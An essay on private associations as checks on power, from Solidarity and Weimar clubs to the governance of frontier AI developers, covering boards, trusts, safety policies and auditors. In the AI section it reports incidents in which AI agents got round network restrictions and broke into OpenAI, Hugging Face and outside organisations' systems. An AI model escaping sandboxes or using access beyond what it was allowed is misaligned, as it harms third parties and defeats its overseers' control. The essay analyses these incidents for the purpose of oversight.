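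Private groups check power mainly by disclosing information and imposing sanctions such as strikes and boycotts. When enough people refuse to cooperate, the effect can come close to a veto.

### Poland under martial law

In August 1980, strikes in the Gdańsk shipyard and elsewhere forced Poland's communist government to accept an independent trade union, Solidarity, which soon had nearly ten million members. On 13 December 1981, General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law, and the police interned thousands of the union's activists. The formal checks failed. The Council of State issued the decrees while parliament was in session, which the constitution did not allow, and parliament approved them afterwards. Poland's constitutional court did not rule the decrees unlawful until 2011.

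Parliament dissolved Solidarity in October 1982, but the union continued to operate underground. Ten days before martial law began, activists in Wrocław had withdrawn 80 million zlotys of union money from the bank and left it with the local archbishop. Printers produced illegal newspapers. Zbigniew Bujak, the union's leader in Warsaw, hid from the police until 1986, which was possible only because many people were willing to shelter him. Catholic parishes collected food and medicine for prisoners' families and opened their halls to banned speakers. When security officers murdered Jerzy Popiełuszko, a priest whose sermons drew huge crowds, the government felt obliged to put the killers on trial.

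None of this stopped martial law, but it left the government without the public's cooperation. In 1987, a referendum on economic reform failed to win the required support of half the registered voters. After more strikes in 1988, the government agreed to negotiate. In the elections of June 1989, Solidarity's candidates won all the seats they were allowed to contest in the lower house (35 per cent of the total) and 99 of the 100 Senate seats.

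Solidarity benefited from a failing economy, money from foreign unions and governments, and Mikhail Gorbachev's unwillingness to send Soviet troops to save the regime. The Church was a cautious ally. On the first day of martial law, its head in Poland, Józef Glemp, appealed to Poles not to fight one another. Still, when the government finally needed someone to negotiate with, Solidarity existed and millions of people trusted it. Private bodies may do more to keep a society able to replace its rulers than to prevent any particular abuse.

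### Montesquieu and Tocqueville

Montesquieu distinguished monarchy, in which one person rules by fixed laws, from despotism, in which one person rules by whim, and he thought the difference depended largely on intermediate powers. A king who has to govern through nobles, clergy, cities and law courts, all with their own privileges, cannot simply do as he likes. Montesquieu warned that if a king abolished those privileges, the country would soon become a popular state or a despotism. He thought a powerful clergy was dangerous in a republic but useful in a monarchy sliding towards despotism, and he gave Spain and Portugal as examples of countries where little else restrained the crown.

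*Rationalism, Pluralism, and the History of Liberal Ideas* (Levy 2016) traces this view to sixteenth-century French Calvinist writers who wanted to justify a right to resist a Catholic king. They gave this right to city and provincial magistrates. Giving it to "the people" would have been harder, because the people have no officers and no agreed way of deciding who speaks for them, whereas a city council can meet, vote and raise money.

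Levy points out that Montesquieu admitted medieval government began with the common people as slaves, and admired only what it became after many of them had gained their freedom. Even then, the intermediate bodies he relied on were mostly privileged groups defending their privileges.

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in the 1830s, asked what could check power in a country without nobles. A great lord can defy a king by himself, but in a society of equals each citizen is weak. In *Democracy in America* (1835–40), he argued that citizens could make up for this by forming associations, which are too large and visible for a government to crush quietly. He also valued the practice associations gave citizens in working together, and called the knowledge of how to combine "the mother of all other forms of knowledge".

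Tocqueville worried about kind governments as well as cruel ones. He imagined a mild, conscientious state that provides for people's needs, manages their affairs and keeps them in permanent childhood. Such a state might break no law and intend no harm, but citizens who had never organised anything would not know how to organise if a worse government followed. He had a similar fear about uniform laws. Reason's *Two Liberalisms* quotes his lament that once the provinces of an empire have lost their own rights and customs, they are no longer difficult to oppress.

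But Tocqueville did not think every association was good for liberty. He wrote that European political associations often resembled armies, whose members obeyed orders and thought more about fighting than persuading. He expected American ones to behave better because almost every white man could vote, so a group that lost at the polls could not plausibly claim to speak for the majority.

### Hobbes, Rousseau and the just state

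Hobbes thought independent bodies were a disease of the state. In *Leviathan*, he compared corporations to "worms in the entrails of a natural man". He also feared any city rich enough to raise its own army, with good reason, since London's money and men had recently helped Parliament defeat the king. Hobbes would have objected to Solidarity too, because he thought even a bad sovereign was better than a civil war.

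Jean-Jacques Rousseau's objection is more troubling for anyone who cares about justice. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he argued that laws are legitimate when they express the general will, which aims at the common good. Citizens find it by voting on what would be good for everybody. Their errors and private interests differ, so they largely cancel out. But if citizens form "partial associations", members start to vote for what suits their group. There are then only as many real opinions as groups, and if one group outnumbers the rest, its private interest becomes law.

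Suppose 99 citizens vote on whether a law is good for everybody, and each has a 60 per cent chance of judging correctly. If they join equal groups and vote as their leaders tell them, and the leaders judge no better than anyone else, the majority is right much less often than if each citizen had voted independently.

| How the citizens vote | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Each judges independently | 98 per cent |
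| Nine groups each follow a leader | 73 per cent |
| Three groups each follow a leader | 65 per cent |
| Everyone follows one source | 60 per cent |

The last row is a problem for Rousseau. Banning associations produces the result in the first row only if citizens then think for themselves. If they all get their information from the government, they would do better with nine quarrelling groups. Rousseau partly conceded this by adding that if a state must have partial associations, it should have many of them and keep them equal.

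His objection grows stronger in one respect as the state becomes more just. Suppose associations resist 80 per cent of a government's bad measures and, by mistake or from selfishness, 10 per cent of its good ones. If half of its 100 measures are bad, associations resist 40 bad ones and 5 good ones, so about 11 per cent of their resistance is misplaced. If only 5 measures are bad, they resist 4 of those and 9 or 10 of the 95 good ones, so about 70 per cent is misplaced. Citizens of a nearly just state would therefore be right to feel that most protests were wrong.

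The protests still have value. If stopping a bad measure does ten times as much good as obstructing a good one does harm, the associations still do about four times as much good as harm in the second case. They become purely harmful only when the government adopts no bad measures, which is impossible because even rulers with perfect motives make honest mistakes. But as serious mistakes become rarer, the benefit shrinks relative to the harm. A just state has better reason to limit strikes that shut down hospitals than to limit newspapers, because a mistaken editorial does little damage.

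Banning associations also gives later rulers a power that the present ones may not have meant them to have. In June 1791, the French revolutionary assembly passed the Le Chapelier law, which banned guilds and workers' associations. Its sponsor, Isaac Le Chapelier, argued, much as Rousseau had, that nothing should stand between private interests and the general interest. The assembly believed it was ending privilege, but by 1810 France had an emperor, Napoleon, whose penal code required government permission for any association of more than twenty people. France did not legalise trade unions until 1884, or most other associations until 1901.

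### Groups that oppress their own members

Liberals disagree about intermediate bodies partly because they fear different oppressors. Those Levy calls pluralists see churches, clubs and local governments as places where free people live as they choose, and as protection against the state. Those he calls rationalists see the same groups as possible local tyrannies and want the state to protect individuals from them. Levy argues that both sides value individual freedom. Since they differ over who is more likely to threaten it, facts about groups and governments should bear on their dispute.

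The Hutterites, a Christian group who farm in colonies and own everything in common, are a hard case for both sides. During the First World War, two Hutterite conscripts who refused to serve died in American military custody, and most of the colonies moved to Canada. Common property and strict discipline presumably made it easier for whole communities to resist and then to leave. Pluralists see making this possible as the purpose of an intermediate body.

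A religious colony in Manitoba expelled several men who had joined another church. The men asked for a share of the property they had spent their lives building up, but the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) that they were entitled to nothing. Members could leave the colony, but they would have to start again with no savings, no home and few skills that an outside employer would want.

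A rationalist would let the state step in, perhaps by making colonies pay departing members a modest sum. A pluralist can reply that paying several members at once might bankrupt a colony, and that officials with the power to rewrite its rules could use that power against any group they disliked. Both are right about the danger they describe. A fixed payment, set by a general law and enforced by courts, seems better than either leaving members trapped or letting a ministry supervise the colony. But it wouldn't help children, who cannot leave and whose schooling may determine whether they can ever do so.

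The rationalist case is sometimes overwhelming. The English historian Lord Acton, who wrote that power tends to corrupt, sympathised with the Confederacy in the American Civil War because he saw the rights of the states as a check on central government. But those rights protected slavery. Enslaved people could not leave, so the southern states' freedom did nothing for them, and only a stronger power could free them. The Catholic Church in Poland is a less extreme example. It sheltered people from the state, but it also protected some of its own clergy, and in 2021 the Vatican disciplined several Polish bishops for mishandling accusations that priests had abused children.

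Levy does not think liberals can settle the matter with a formula. In a passage from his book quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Rationalism, Pluralism, & Freedom* (2015), he writes that "states and intermediate groups alike can oppress", and that no compromise between the two views is wholly satisfactory. That seems right in general, but it leaves room for judgement about particular powers. A state can do a great deal for group members by punishing violence and protecting their freedom to leave, without deciding what a church should teach or whom a union should elect.

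### Clubs and the Nazi Party

In the 1950s, writers such as Hannah Arendt and William Kornhauser argued that dictators recruit lonely people who belong to no groups. If so, a country with many clubs should be fairly safe from dictatorship. The political scientist Robert Putnam later argued that clubs also help democracies work well, because even choirs and bird-watching societies teach people to cooperate and trust one another.

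In *Civil Society and the Collapse of the Weimar Republic*, Berman (1997) tested these ideas against the history of Germany's first democracy. Germans were keen joiners of voluntary groups. As middle-class voters lost faith in their parties during the 1920s, they put more energy into clubs and veterans' leagues. The Nazi Party, which won only 2.6 per cent of the vote in 1928, found trained organisers in these groups. In the university town of Marburg, at least 200 party supporters held 375 memberships in other groups by January 1933, and about a quarter of voluntary groups had at least one Nazi member.

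The Nazi Party also took over whole organisations. The Reichslandbund, a farmers' league with 5.6 million members, had worked with several conservative parties. From 1930, the Nazi agricultural chief Walther Darré set out to take control of it by "conquering one position after another from within". His supporters took junior posts and then senior ones, including one of the league's four presidencies. The league endorsed the party in 1932, and its money, information and loyal members now helped Hitler.

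Berman concludes that associations are a "politically neutral multiplier", meaning that they strengthen whatever politics surrounds them. Her study cannot prove this because it covers only Germany, which also had a depression, a recent military defeat and a hated peace treaty. It also cannot show whether towns with fewer clubs did better.

In *Bowling for Fascism*, Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017) compared Nazi Party entry in towns with more and fewer clubs. They found usable old city directories for 229 towns and cities, counted 22,127 associations in them, and matched these with a sample of Nazi membership cards. Between 1925 and January 1933, about 35 in every 1,000 people joined the party in towns with more clubs per person than the median town, compared with about 28 in the other towns.

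The link between clubs and Nazi recruitment persisted after the researchers allowed for population, religion and the share of manual workers. Chess clubs and choirs predicted recruitment as well as military clubs did. Some towns may have had both more clubs and more sympathy for extreme nationalism, which could account for the link. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the number of clubs in the 1860s to predict the number in the 1920s, and still found a strong link. Many early clubs grew out of the movement behind the 1848 revolution, which wanted parliaments and free speech, so Nazi sympathies are unlikely to explain why those clubs existed. But when the researchers compared only towns within the same state, the link weakened by about half and was only weakly statistically significant.

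The link between club density and Nazi recruitment also depended heavily on regional government. The researchers rated each German state by how long its governments and ruling parties had lasted and how long moderate democratic parties had been in office. The table shows how many standard deviations Nazi recruitment rose for each standard deviation increase in club density. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely towns typically differ.

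| Type of state | Towns | Rise in Nazi recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable government | 58 | 0.44 |
| Prussia, fairly stable | 119 | 0.14, possibly chance |
| Other stable government | 48 | None |

Prussia had the same coalition for most of the period. Its parliament could not remove a government without agreeing on a successor, and its police banned party uniforms and for long periods stopped Hitler from speaking. Satyanath and colleagues suggest that working institutions limited the harmful effects of clubs. Their result, though, concerns the link between clubs and Nazi recruitment, not whether a state was safe from Nazi government. Anhalt, which had the most stable government by their measure, got a Nazi prime minister in May 1932.

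For the question of checks, the most important limitation of "Bowling for Fascism" is that it left out religious and political associations, so its results describe gymnasts and rabbit breeders better than churches and unions. Berman notes that Catholics and industrial workers, whose parties had close ties to a wide range of associations, were less likely than other groups to vote Nazi. This is some evidence that associations with a purpose and a political ally resist better than social clubs with neither. Having both did not save the unions, which had no equivalent of the Polish Church to shelter them when the new regime seized their offices on 2 May 1933.

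In *Uncivil Civil Society*, Berman (2021) argues more hopefully that associations help democracy when they bring different kinds of people together and harm it when they deepen existing divisions. The German figures do not support this very well, because clubs that mixed social groups also predicted Nazi recruitment. The Netherlands is also a difficulty for this view, because democracy survived there until the German invasion of 1940 even though Catholics, Protestants and socialists had separate unions, schools, broadcasters and sports clubs. The political scientist Arend Lijphart credited this to leaders' willingness to bargain across those divisions, which fits Berman's wider claim that the effect of associations depends on political institutions.

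### Civil society and democratic survival

Germany and Italy have strongly influenced this debate, partly because researchers long lacked comparable figures for other countries, as *Civil Society, Party Institutionalization, and Democratic Breakdown in the Interwar Period* points out. Even the Italian evidence is mixed. One study of 20 regions found that associations helped fascism spread, while another found that they held it back in some elections.

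Larger comparative studies give more favourable results for civil society. In *Institutional Subsystems and the Survival of Democracy*, Bernhard, Hicken and colleagues (2015) examined every democratic breakdown from 1900 to 2001. They estimated separately whether a democracy ever becomes safe from collapse and, if it does not, how long it lasts. Organised parties and civil society both delayed breakdown in democracies that were still at risk. A strong party system was also critical to making democracy secure. Bernhard and colleagues argue that these organisations have this effect because they can credibly threaten to punish anyone who attacks the system, much as Solidarity could threaten a strike.

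In *Unity makes strength*, Panzano and Tomini (2026) compared 69 periods of decline that started in democracies between 2000 and 2023. They recorded whether courts, officials, opposition parties, protesters or foreign governments had resisted, and looked for combinations that regularly went with democracy's survival. Two were especially consistent, and both included peaceful protest and resistance by courts or officials. One also included resistance by opposition parties, and the other included foreign pressure.

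This method identifies patterns but cannot measure how much difference a protest made. People may also protest more where the government is too weak to stop them, and such a government is less likely to destroy democracy anyway. Some democracies survived with little resistance. Counting protests also reveals little about the unions, churches or student groups that may have organised them. Still, the pattern makes sense, because protesters cannot annul a decree and a court that declares one illegal may have no means to enforce its ruling. In South Korea in 2024, people gathered outside the National Assembly and helped some members get past the police to vote against martial law.

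The studies conflict less than they appear to. Associations help defend a democracy when courts and parties work alongside them, but a movement that wants to end democracy can use associations when parties have lost the public's trust. Poland shows that associations can sometimes hold out without any formal check, though the Polish opposition had to wait more than seven years.

### Money, rivals and the freedom to leave

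Madison argued that judges' independence would mean little if the legislature set their pay, and the same applies to an association that depends on a minister's grant. A charity that gets 80 per cent of its income from one ministry will hesitate to criticise it, even if the minister makes no threats. A single rich donor can have the same effect. Small subscriptions are safer. If a group has 20,000 members who pay 10 each, a campaign that frightens off 1,000 of them costs it only 5 per cent of its income. Foreign money may keep a group alive when domestic donors are afraid, as it did in Poland, but it also gives the government an excuse to act against the group. Since 2012, Russia has required groups that receive foreign funds and engage in what it considers political activity to register as "foreign agents".

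Independence from the government does not fully protect an association, because a movement can capture it before entering government. The Reichslandbund was independent of the state when Darré's supporters took it over. Its size made it worth capturing, since whoever controlled its leadership could speak for millions of farmers. Several smaller leagues with separate leaders would have been harder to capture, and any that held out could have warned members of the others. Rousseau's advice to have many associations of roughly equal size is therefore good even for people who reject the rest of his argument. Rival groups can also expose one another's failings, whereas a single national federation has little reason to expose its own.

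Freedom to leave protects an association's members and makes its support believable. The official unions in communist countries had millions of members, but people joined partly for holidays and other benefits, so membership was little evidence of loyalty. By contrast, people joined Solidarity even though they could lose their jobs for it.

But leaving can also speed up a capture. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that the people who care most about an organisation's decline may be the first to leave, which removes its best critics. If every farmer who disliked the Nazis had quit the Reichslandbund, Darré would have captured it sooner. Members therefore also need some power inside the group, such as electing its officers by secret ballot. A rule that newcomers must wait two years before voting or standing for office would slow down activists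 who join to take over. But it would not have stopped Emil Wissner, a Marburg salesman whose case Satyanath and colleagues describe. He had been active in local gymnastics clubs for 25 years when he joined the Nazi Party in 1929 and began recruiting his fellow members.

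## Whether the argument carries over to AI developers

A private body that can restrain a government may itself need checks. The Hutterite colonies and the Polish Church both sheltered people from the state, and both had power over people who found it hard to leave or complain. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, pose the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the leaders of one such company are honest, take the dangers of their work seriously, and would rather lose money than cause a disaster. The insurance argument supports checks even on good rulers, so it might also support checks on this company. But a company differs from a state in ways that strengthen some of the argument's six premises and weaken others.

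### Writers who make the comparison

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, made the comparison in *All Watched Over*, a July 2026 essay on his blog Windows on Theory. He was responding to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had suggested, with many doubts, that AI systems might one day decide how to distribute resources among people. Barak thinks this would make the AI something close to a benevolent dictator. He writes that developers should train good behaviour into a model, but that its personality is "never a substitute for our democratic process". He attributes the survival of the United States to its checks and balances rather than the virtue of its presidents. He therefore wants nobody to have a monopoly on intelligence, whether a government, a safety-minded company or the AI itself.

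Two objections would support that conclusion. The first is that whoever trains a model can retrain it, so its good character is no more permanent than a good minister's. The second is that people who depended on a kind machine for their income would be in much the same position as the slave of a kind master in Pettit's example, even if nobody ever retrained the machine.

Barak's remedy, spreading power over AI widely, is harder to assess. He warns that governments have used real threats, such as Soviet spies in the McCarthy era, to justify taking away freedoms. But spreading a capability is different from checking it. Constitutions check military power by dividing control of one army among several institutions. If anyone can download a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), no single company can use that model to dominate the others, but nobody can withdraw it either.

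*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on institutions inside and around the company. It defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, and stop it while stopping still makes a difference, with consequences for those people if they fail to act. It says every developer should state publicly who inside the company can say no, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI systems build new ones faster than anyone can check them. A good answer would include a named person, a date, a number, and a way to stop that someone has used or tested.

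Their proposals come in stages. A developer could start alone, by recording who made each important decision and who objected beforehand. Next, developers would sign contracts accepting a supervisor with access to the company, separate funding and the power to halt a short list of actions. Legislation would follow, because a developer could withdraw from a contract when it mattered most. They support this approach with a list of fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to quarantine, and report that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. They chose the fifty themselves, so the list is better as an illustration of the pattern than as proof. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

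*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) extends checks on power from AI companies to their products. It treats some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises, and proposes checks and balances among all four. It bases this on what the systems do and does not claim that they are persons. But an AI system cannot pay a fine or appear in court, so restraining one usually means restraining the company that runs it.

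### What a company cannot do

An AI developer lacks the powers that make a bad government so dangerous. It cannot arrest its critics, postpone an election or send soldiers into parliament. Courts can order it to pay damages, rivals can take its business, and legislatures can pass regulations that force it to close. Its customers can also leave quickly, whereas citizens have to emigrate to leave a bad government. Someone could reasonably conclude that developers already face stronger checks than any government does.

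But these restraints depend on information, and developers do much of their riskiest work in private. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got round network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and testing. They broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a United Nations panel's brief, report that engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. Before the audit, customers could not have left over the incident, because even the company's engineers did not understand it.

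Customers who leave a developer also need a better one to go to. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and if all of them are hurrying, a customer who leaves one will probably join another that is hurrying too. Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that competition will instead encourage checks, because a hospital or a bank can more easily defend using a model if it can say who checked the model. They admit that this will happen only if buyers, insurers and investors ask who checked a model and act on the answer.

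People who are not customers have no influence through the market. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations. Even if those organisations had been customers, cancelling their subscriptions would not have protected them. They could sue, but damages are a poor remedy when the harm exceeds the company's assets or kills the people who would have sued.

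The differences between companies and states matter most for ordinary products, where problems such as a chatbot's bad travel advice can be handled without a constitutional theory. They matter least for training and testing that outsiders cannot see and that could hurt people who never agreed to it.

### Good intentions and new owners

The premise that citizens cannot be sure of their rulers applies at least as well to AI developers. Even an honest chief executive may not be able to find out what her own model can do, whereas an honest minister can usually find out whether money is missing. In explaining a change to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that some of its models had clearly come close to its danger thresholds but that it could not tell whether they had passed them. Its models did so well on quick tests of biological knowledge that the company could no longer argue strongly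 that they were safe, but the same tests could not show that they were dangerous. A developer's good character does not remove this uncertainty, so the case for outside review rests on the risk of error as much as on distrust.

Control of an AI developer can change hands, as control of a government can. A founder can retire, a larger company can buy the firm, or shareholders can replace the board. Even if the same people stay in charge, they can come under more financial pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. They add that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company with few debts can afford a six-month delay more easily than one that has promised to pay for data centres years ahead. A well-meaning leader may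 therefore find it harder to stop later, when the models are more dangerous.

The number of developers also matters, because a country has one government at a time but there are several AI developers, and a single reckless one may be enough to cause a disaster. If five developers each had a 2 per cent chance a year of coming under reckless leadership, and these chances were independent, the chance of this happening to at least one of them in a given year would be almost 10 per cent (1 − 0.98^5). A perfect check on one of the five would lower this only to about 8 per cent.

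### Harm and speed

A company can withdraw most faulty products, but an AI developer cannot withdraw weights that a thief has copied or a weapon that someone has built with a model's help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers dangers of this kind, including help with chemical and biological weapons and sabotage by AI systems that tamper with their successors' training. Researchers disagree widely about how likely such disasters are. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that looks for weaknesses in the company's safety methods, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, but many others think it far lower. OpenAI eventually stopped its agents in 2026, and the UN panel concluded only that this success offers no assurance about more capable systems.

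A very large but very uncertain harm is a better reason for strong checks on a few decisions than for weak checks on everything. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a supervisor stop a developer from starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting agents act outside a closed test environment.

The premise that citizens cannot build checks once they need them is weaker for companies than for states, because a tyrant can dissolve parliament, while a developer cannot stop it from creating a regulator next year. The reply is that a regulator created next year may come too late. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out how much its models help people with biology, and it says that more powerful models are available before such studies finish.

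Suppose a developer produces a new generation of models every four months, and an outside team needs six months to review one. In two years the developer produces six generations, and the team can review only four. A second team would clear the backlog, but each review would still end two months after the next generation came out. Only a faster review, or a rule that the next step must wait for the review, would fix this. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish how long each generation took to build and to check, and say in advance what reviewers must finish before work moves on. They do not claim that checking must take less time than building, and they expect companies to game both numbers.

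### The cost of stopping alone

An audit office costs money for salaries, but a check that makes an AI developer wait may also make it lose its lead. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Vermeule's method of weighing every risk applies directly to such a delay.

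Suppose the world faces a 1 per cent yearly risk of disaster when a careful developer leads and a 3 per cent risk when a careless one does. The careful developer has an 80 per cent chance of leading, so the overall risk is 1.4 per cent. A check halves the careful developer's risk to 0.5 per cent but slows that developer down. If the careless rival's chance of leading then rises from 20 to 50 per cent, the overall risk rises to 1.75 per cent. If it rises only to 30 per cent, the overall risk falls to 1.25 per cent. The check lowers the overall risk as long as the rival's chance stays below 36 per cent.

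But every developer can use this argument to refuse the check, since each can believe that it is the careful one. A company's estimate of how far it would fall behind deserves the same suspicion as a ministry's estimate of how much its auditors cost. The argument also applies only to checks that slow one company and not its rivals. Publishing the name of the person who approved a release causes little delay, and a rule that delays all the leading developers equally doesn't change their order. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore suggest that binding stops take effect only when a set number of developers have signed, as some treaties do.

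### Boards, trusts and committees

The remaining premise is that checks work when someone uses them. The best-known test came at OpenAI, where a nonprofit board then controlled the company and investors had no vote on the board. On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

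A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety, so this was not a test of a safety stop. The staff may also have been right to revolt, in which case they corrected a mistake. But the power to dismiss a chief executive is worth little if the people and money the company depends on will leave with him. The board also had few allies because it had given the public almost no reasons for its decision.

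OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in 2024. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it describes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company.

| Body | Who chooses its members | What it can block | Who can remove or weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2023 | The board itself | Anything, by replacing the chief executive | Nobody formally, but staff and investors forced most of it out |
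| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's nonprofit board | The release of a model | The board, though OpenAI gave undertakings about the committee to two state attorneys general in 2025 |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Some risk reports, and other decisions indirectly through the directors it appoints | A large enough majority of stockholders |

Under OpenAI's published safety framework, the committee may review decisions and demand information, and the board may reverse management's decisions, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes. Outsiders cannot tell how well this works because the committee does not publish its decisions, as Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* complains.

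In that article, a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board offers the Board as a model. The Board now chooses its own members, and Meta must obey its rulings on particular posts, though not its wider recommendations. Meta is still its only funder. Restoring a deleted video also costs Meta almost nothing, so Meta's compliance is weak evidence that a company would accept a ruling that delayed a model on which it had spent billions.

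The Trust's greatest power is over Anthropic's board. Anthropic says that Trust-appointed directors became a majority when Vas Narasimhan joined. The Trust has less power over particular decisions. Under the July 2026 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk report is adequate and whether to go ahead, and then inform the board and the Trust. The report needs approval from both bodies only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals create anyway. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a report and reject the company's choice of reviewer.

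If the Trust objected to an ordinary launch, its strongest response would be to replace directors, who could then replace the chief executive. That might go better than the OpenAI board's attempt to remove its chief executive, especially if the trustees explained their reasons. But nobody knows whether it would, and Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". Their example is the Swiss bank regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse but never used the strongest ones before the bank collapsed in 2023.

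### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how far developers commit themselves to oversight of this kind. They examined the safety frameworks in which twelve companies explain how they will assess and manage catastrophic risks. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, with scores for each criterion ranging from 0 per cent (no mention) to 100 per cent (exemplary). Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all the scores.

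Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent, and independent oversight was especially weak. The median governance score was 20 per cent, but a company could have scored 75 per cent by matching the best existing commitment on every criterion.

| Commitment | Highest score | Companies with little or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A senior executive responsible for risk | Anthropic, 75 per cent | 8 scored 0 |
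| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50 per cent | 7 scored 0 |
| Oversight of risk by the board | OpenAI and Naver, 90 per cent | 9 scored 10 per cent or less |
| An oversight body outside the board | Anthropic, 75 per cent | 10 scored 0 |
| No interference with outside evaluators' findings | None | 12 scored 0 |

The scores measure what developers promise rather than what they do. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although it had promised in its framework to share such results. A developer with good internal practices but a framework with little detail would score badly. The study discloses that SaferAI, the organisation behind it, helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

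A developer can also score highly for something weaker than a check. OpenAI received 90 per cent for its Safety Advisory Group, a committee that reviews risks and makes recommendations, although the company's leaders can decide without it. The group is therefore more like the adviser a minister can ignore than like a court.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Stelling and colleagues scored a version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that the company replaced two months later. The original policy, from September 2023, described levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fall behind.

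The promise always had an escape clause. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, reports that the clause at first covered only an "extreme emergency". The second version widened it to cases in which a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the general promise. It now commits to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead in building such a model, and the second is when every rival that has one, or soon will, has strong safeguards. Neither covers a close race in which at least one rival lacks strong safeguards, a situation Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for. In April, the company added that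 it might pause in other cases. Under the current policy, it promises to "strongly consider" doing so but is not obliged to.

Anthropic gave other reasons besides competition. It had hoped that its thresholds would create agreement about when danger had arrived, but the evidence was too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments. American politics had turned towards growth and competitiveness. Some later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve, since the research institute RAND had described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined these safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. As a further reason, Williams and Freund report that the old rule discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because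 the admission could trigger a pause.

In place of the promise, Anthropic committed to publishing a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. In each report, the company must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and must acknowledge significant risks even when rivals' models are just as dangerous.

Just Security's article accuses Anthropic of having "quietly gutted" its central safeguard, though the company announced the change and explained it at length. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer trust developers' promises at all. Williams and Freund were hostile to the change at first but came to view it more favourably, because they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would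 not keep. They still worry that a report admitting unacceptable danger would attract much less attention than a pause, and that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports. They also think Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework", because outside review is compulsory only in rare cases.

The old policy does seem to have changed what Anthropic did. In May 2025, the company activated stronger safeguards against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons, and it says the policy pushed it to develop them. It also says it could put these safeguards in place without outside help. It then loosened the policy before it had to introduce more demanding ones. This is one case, and most of the evidence comes from the company, but it suggests that a self-imposed rule works better against inertia than against a strong reason to break it.

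The policy was also never a check in the strict sense, because the company could change it without anyone else's permission. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, the board approves them, and the Trust only has a right to be consulted. Publishing the policy still let critics compare the old text with the new one and object.

California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Large developers spend far more than that on computing, and they can avoid the fine by rewriting the framework before they violate it. A promise to pause would be more binding if the company could weaken it only with the consent of someone who would lose nothing from the pause.

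## Independent auditors

An outside auditor might seem the obvious person to hold that power of consent. But an auditor whom the company has hired does have something to lose, because a company that dislikes her report can hire somebody else next year. She may be independent in some respects and dependent in others, so it helps to ask five separate questions:

1. Who selects the auditor?
2. Who pays her?
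3. What may she see?
4. Who decides what she can publish?
5. Who has to act on her findings?

How an auditor is chosen and paid affects whether she wants to find problems, and her access affects whether she can. Even an honest and well-informed auditor will change little if nobody else may read her report or nobody has to respond to it.

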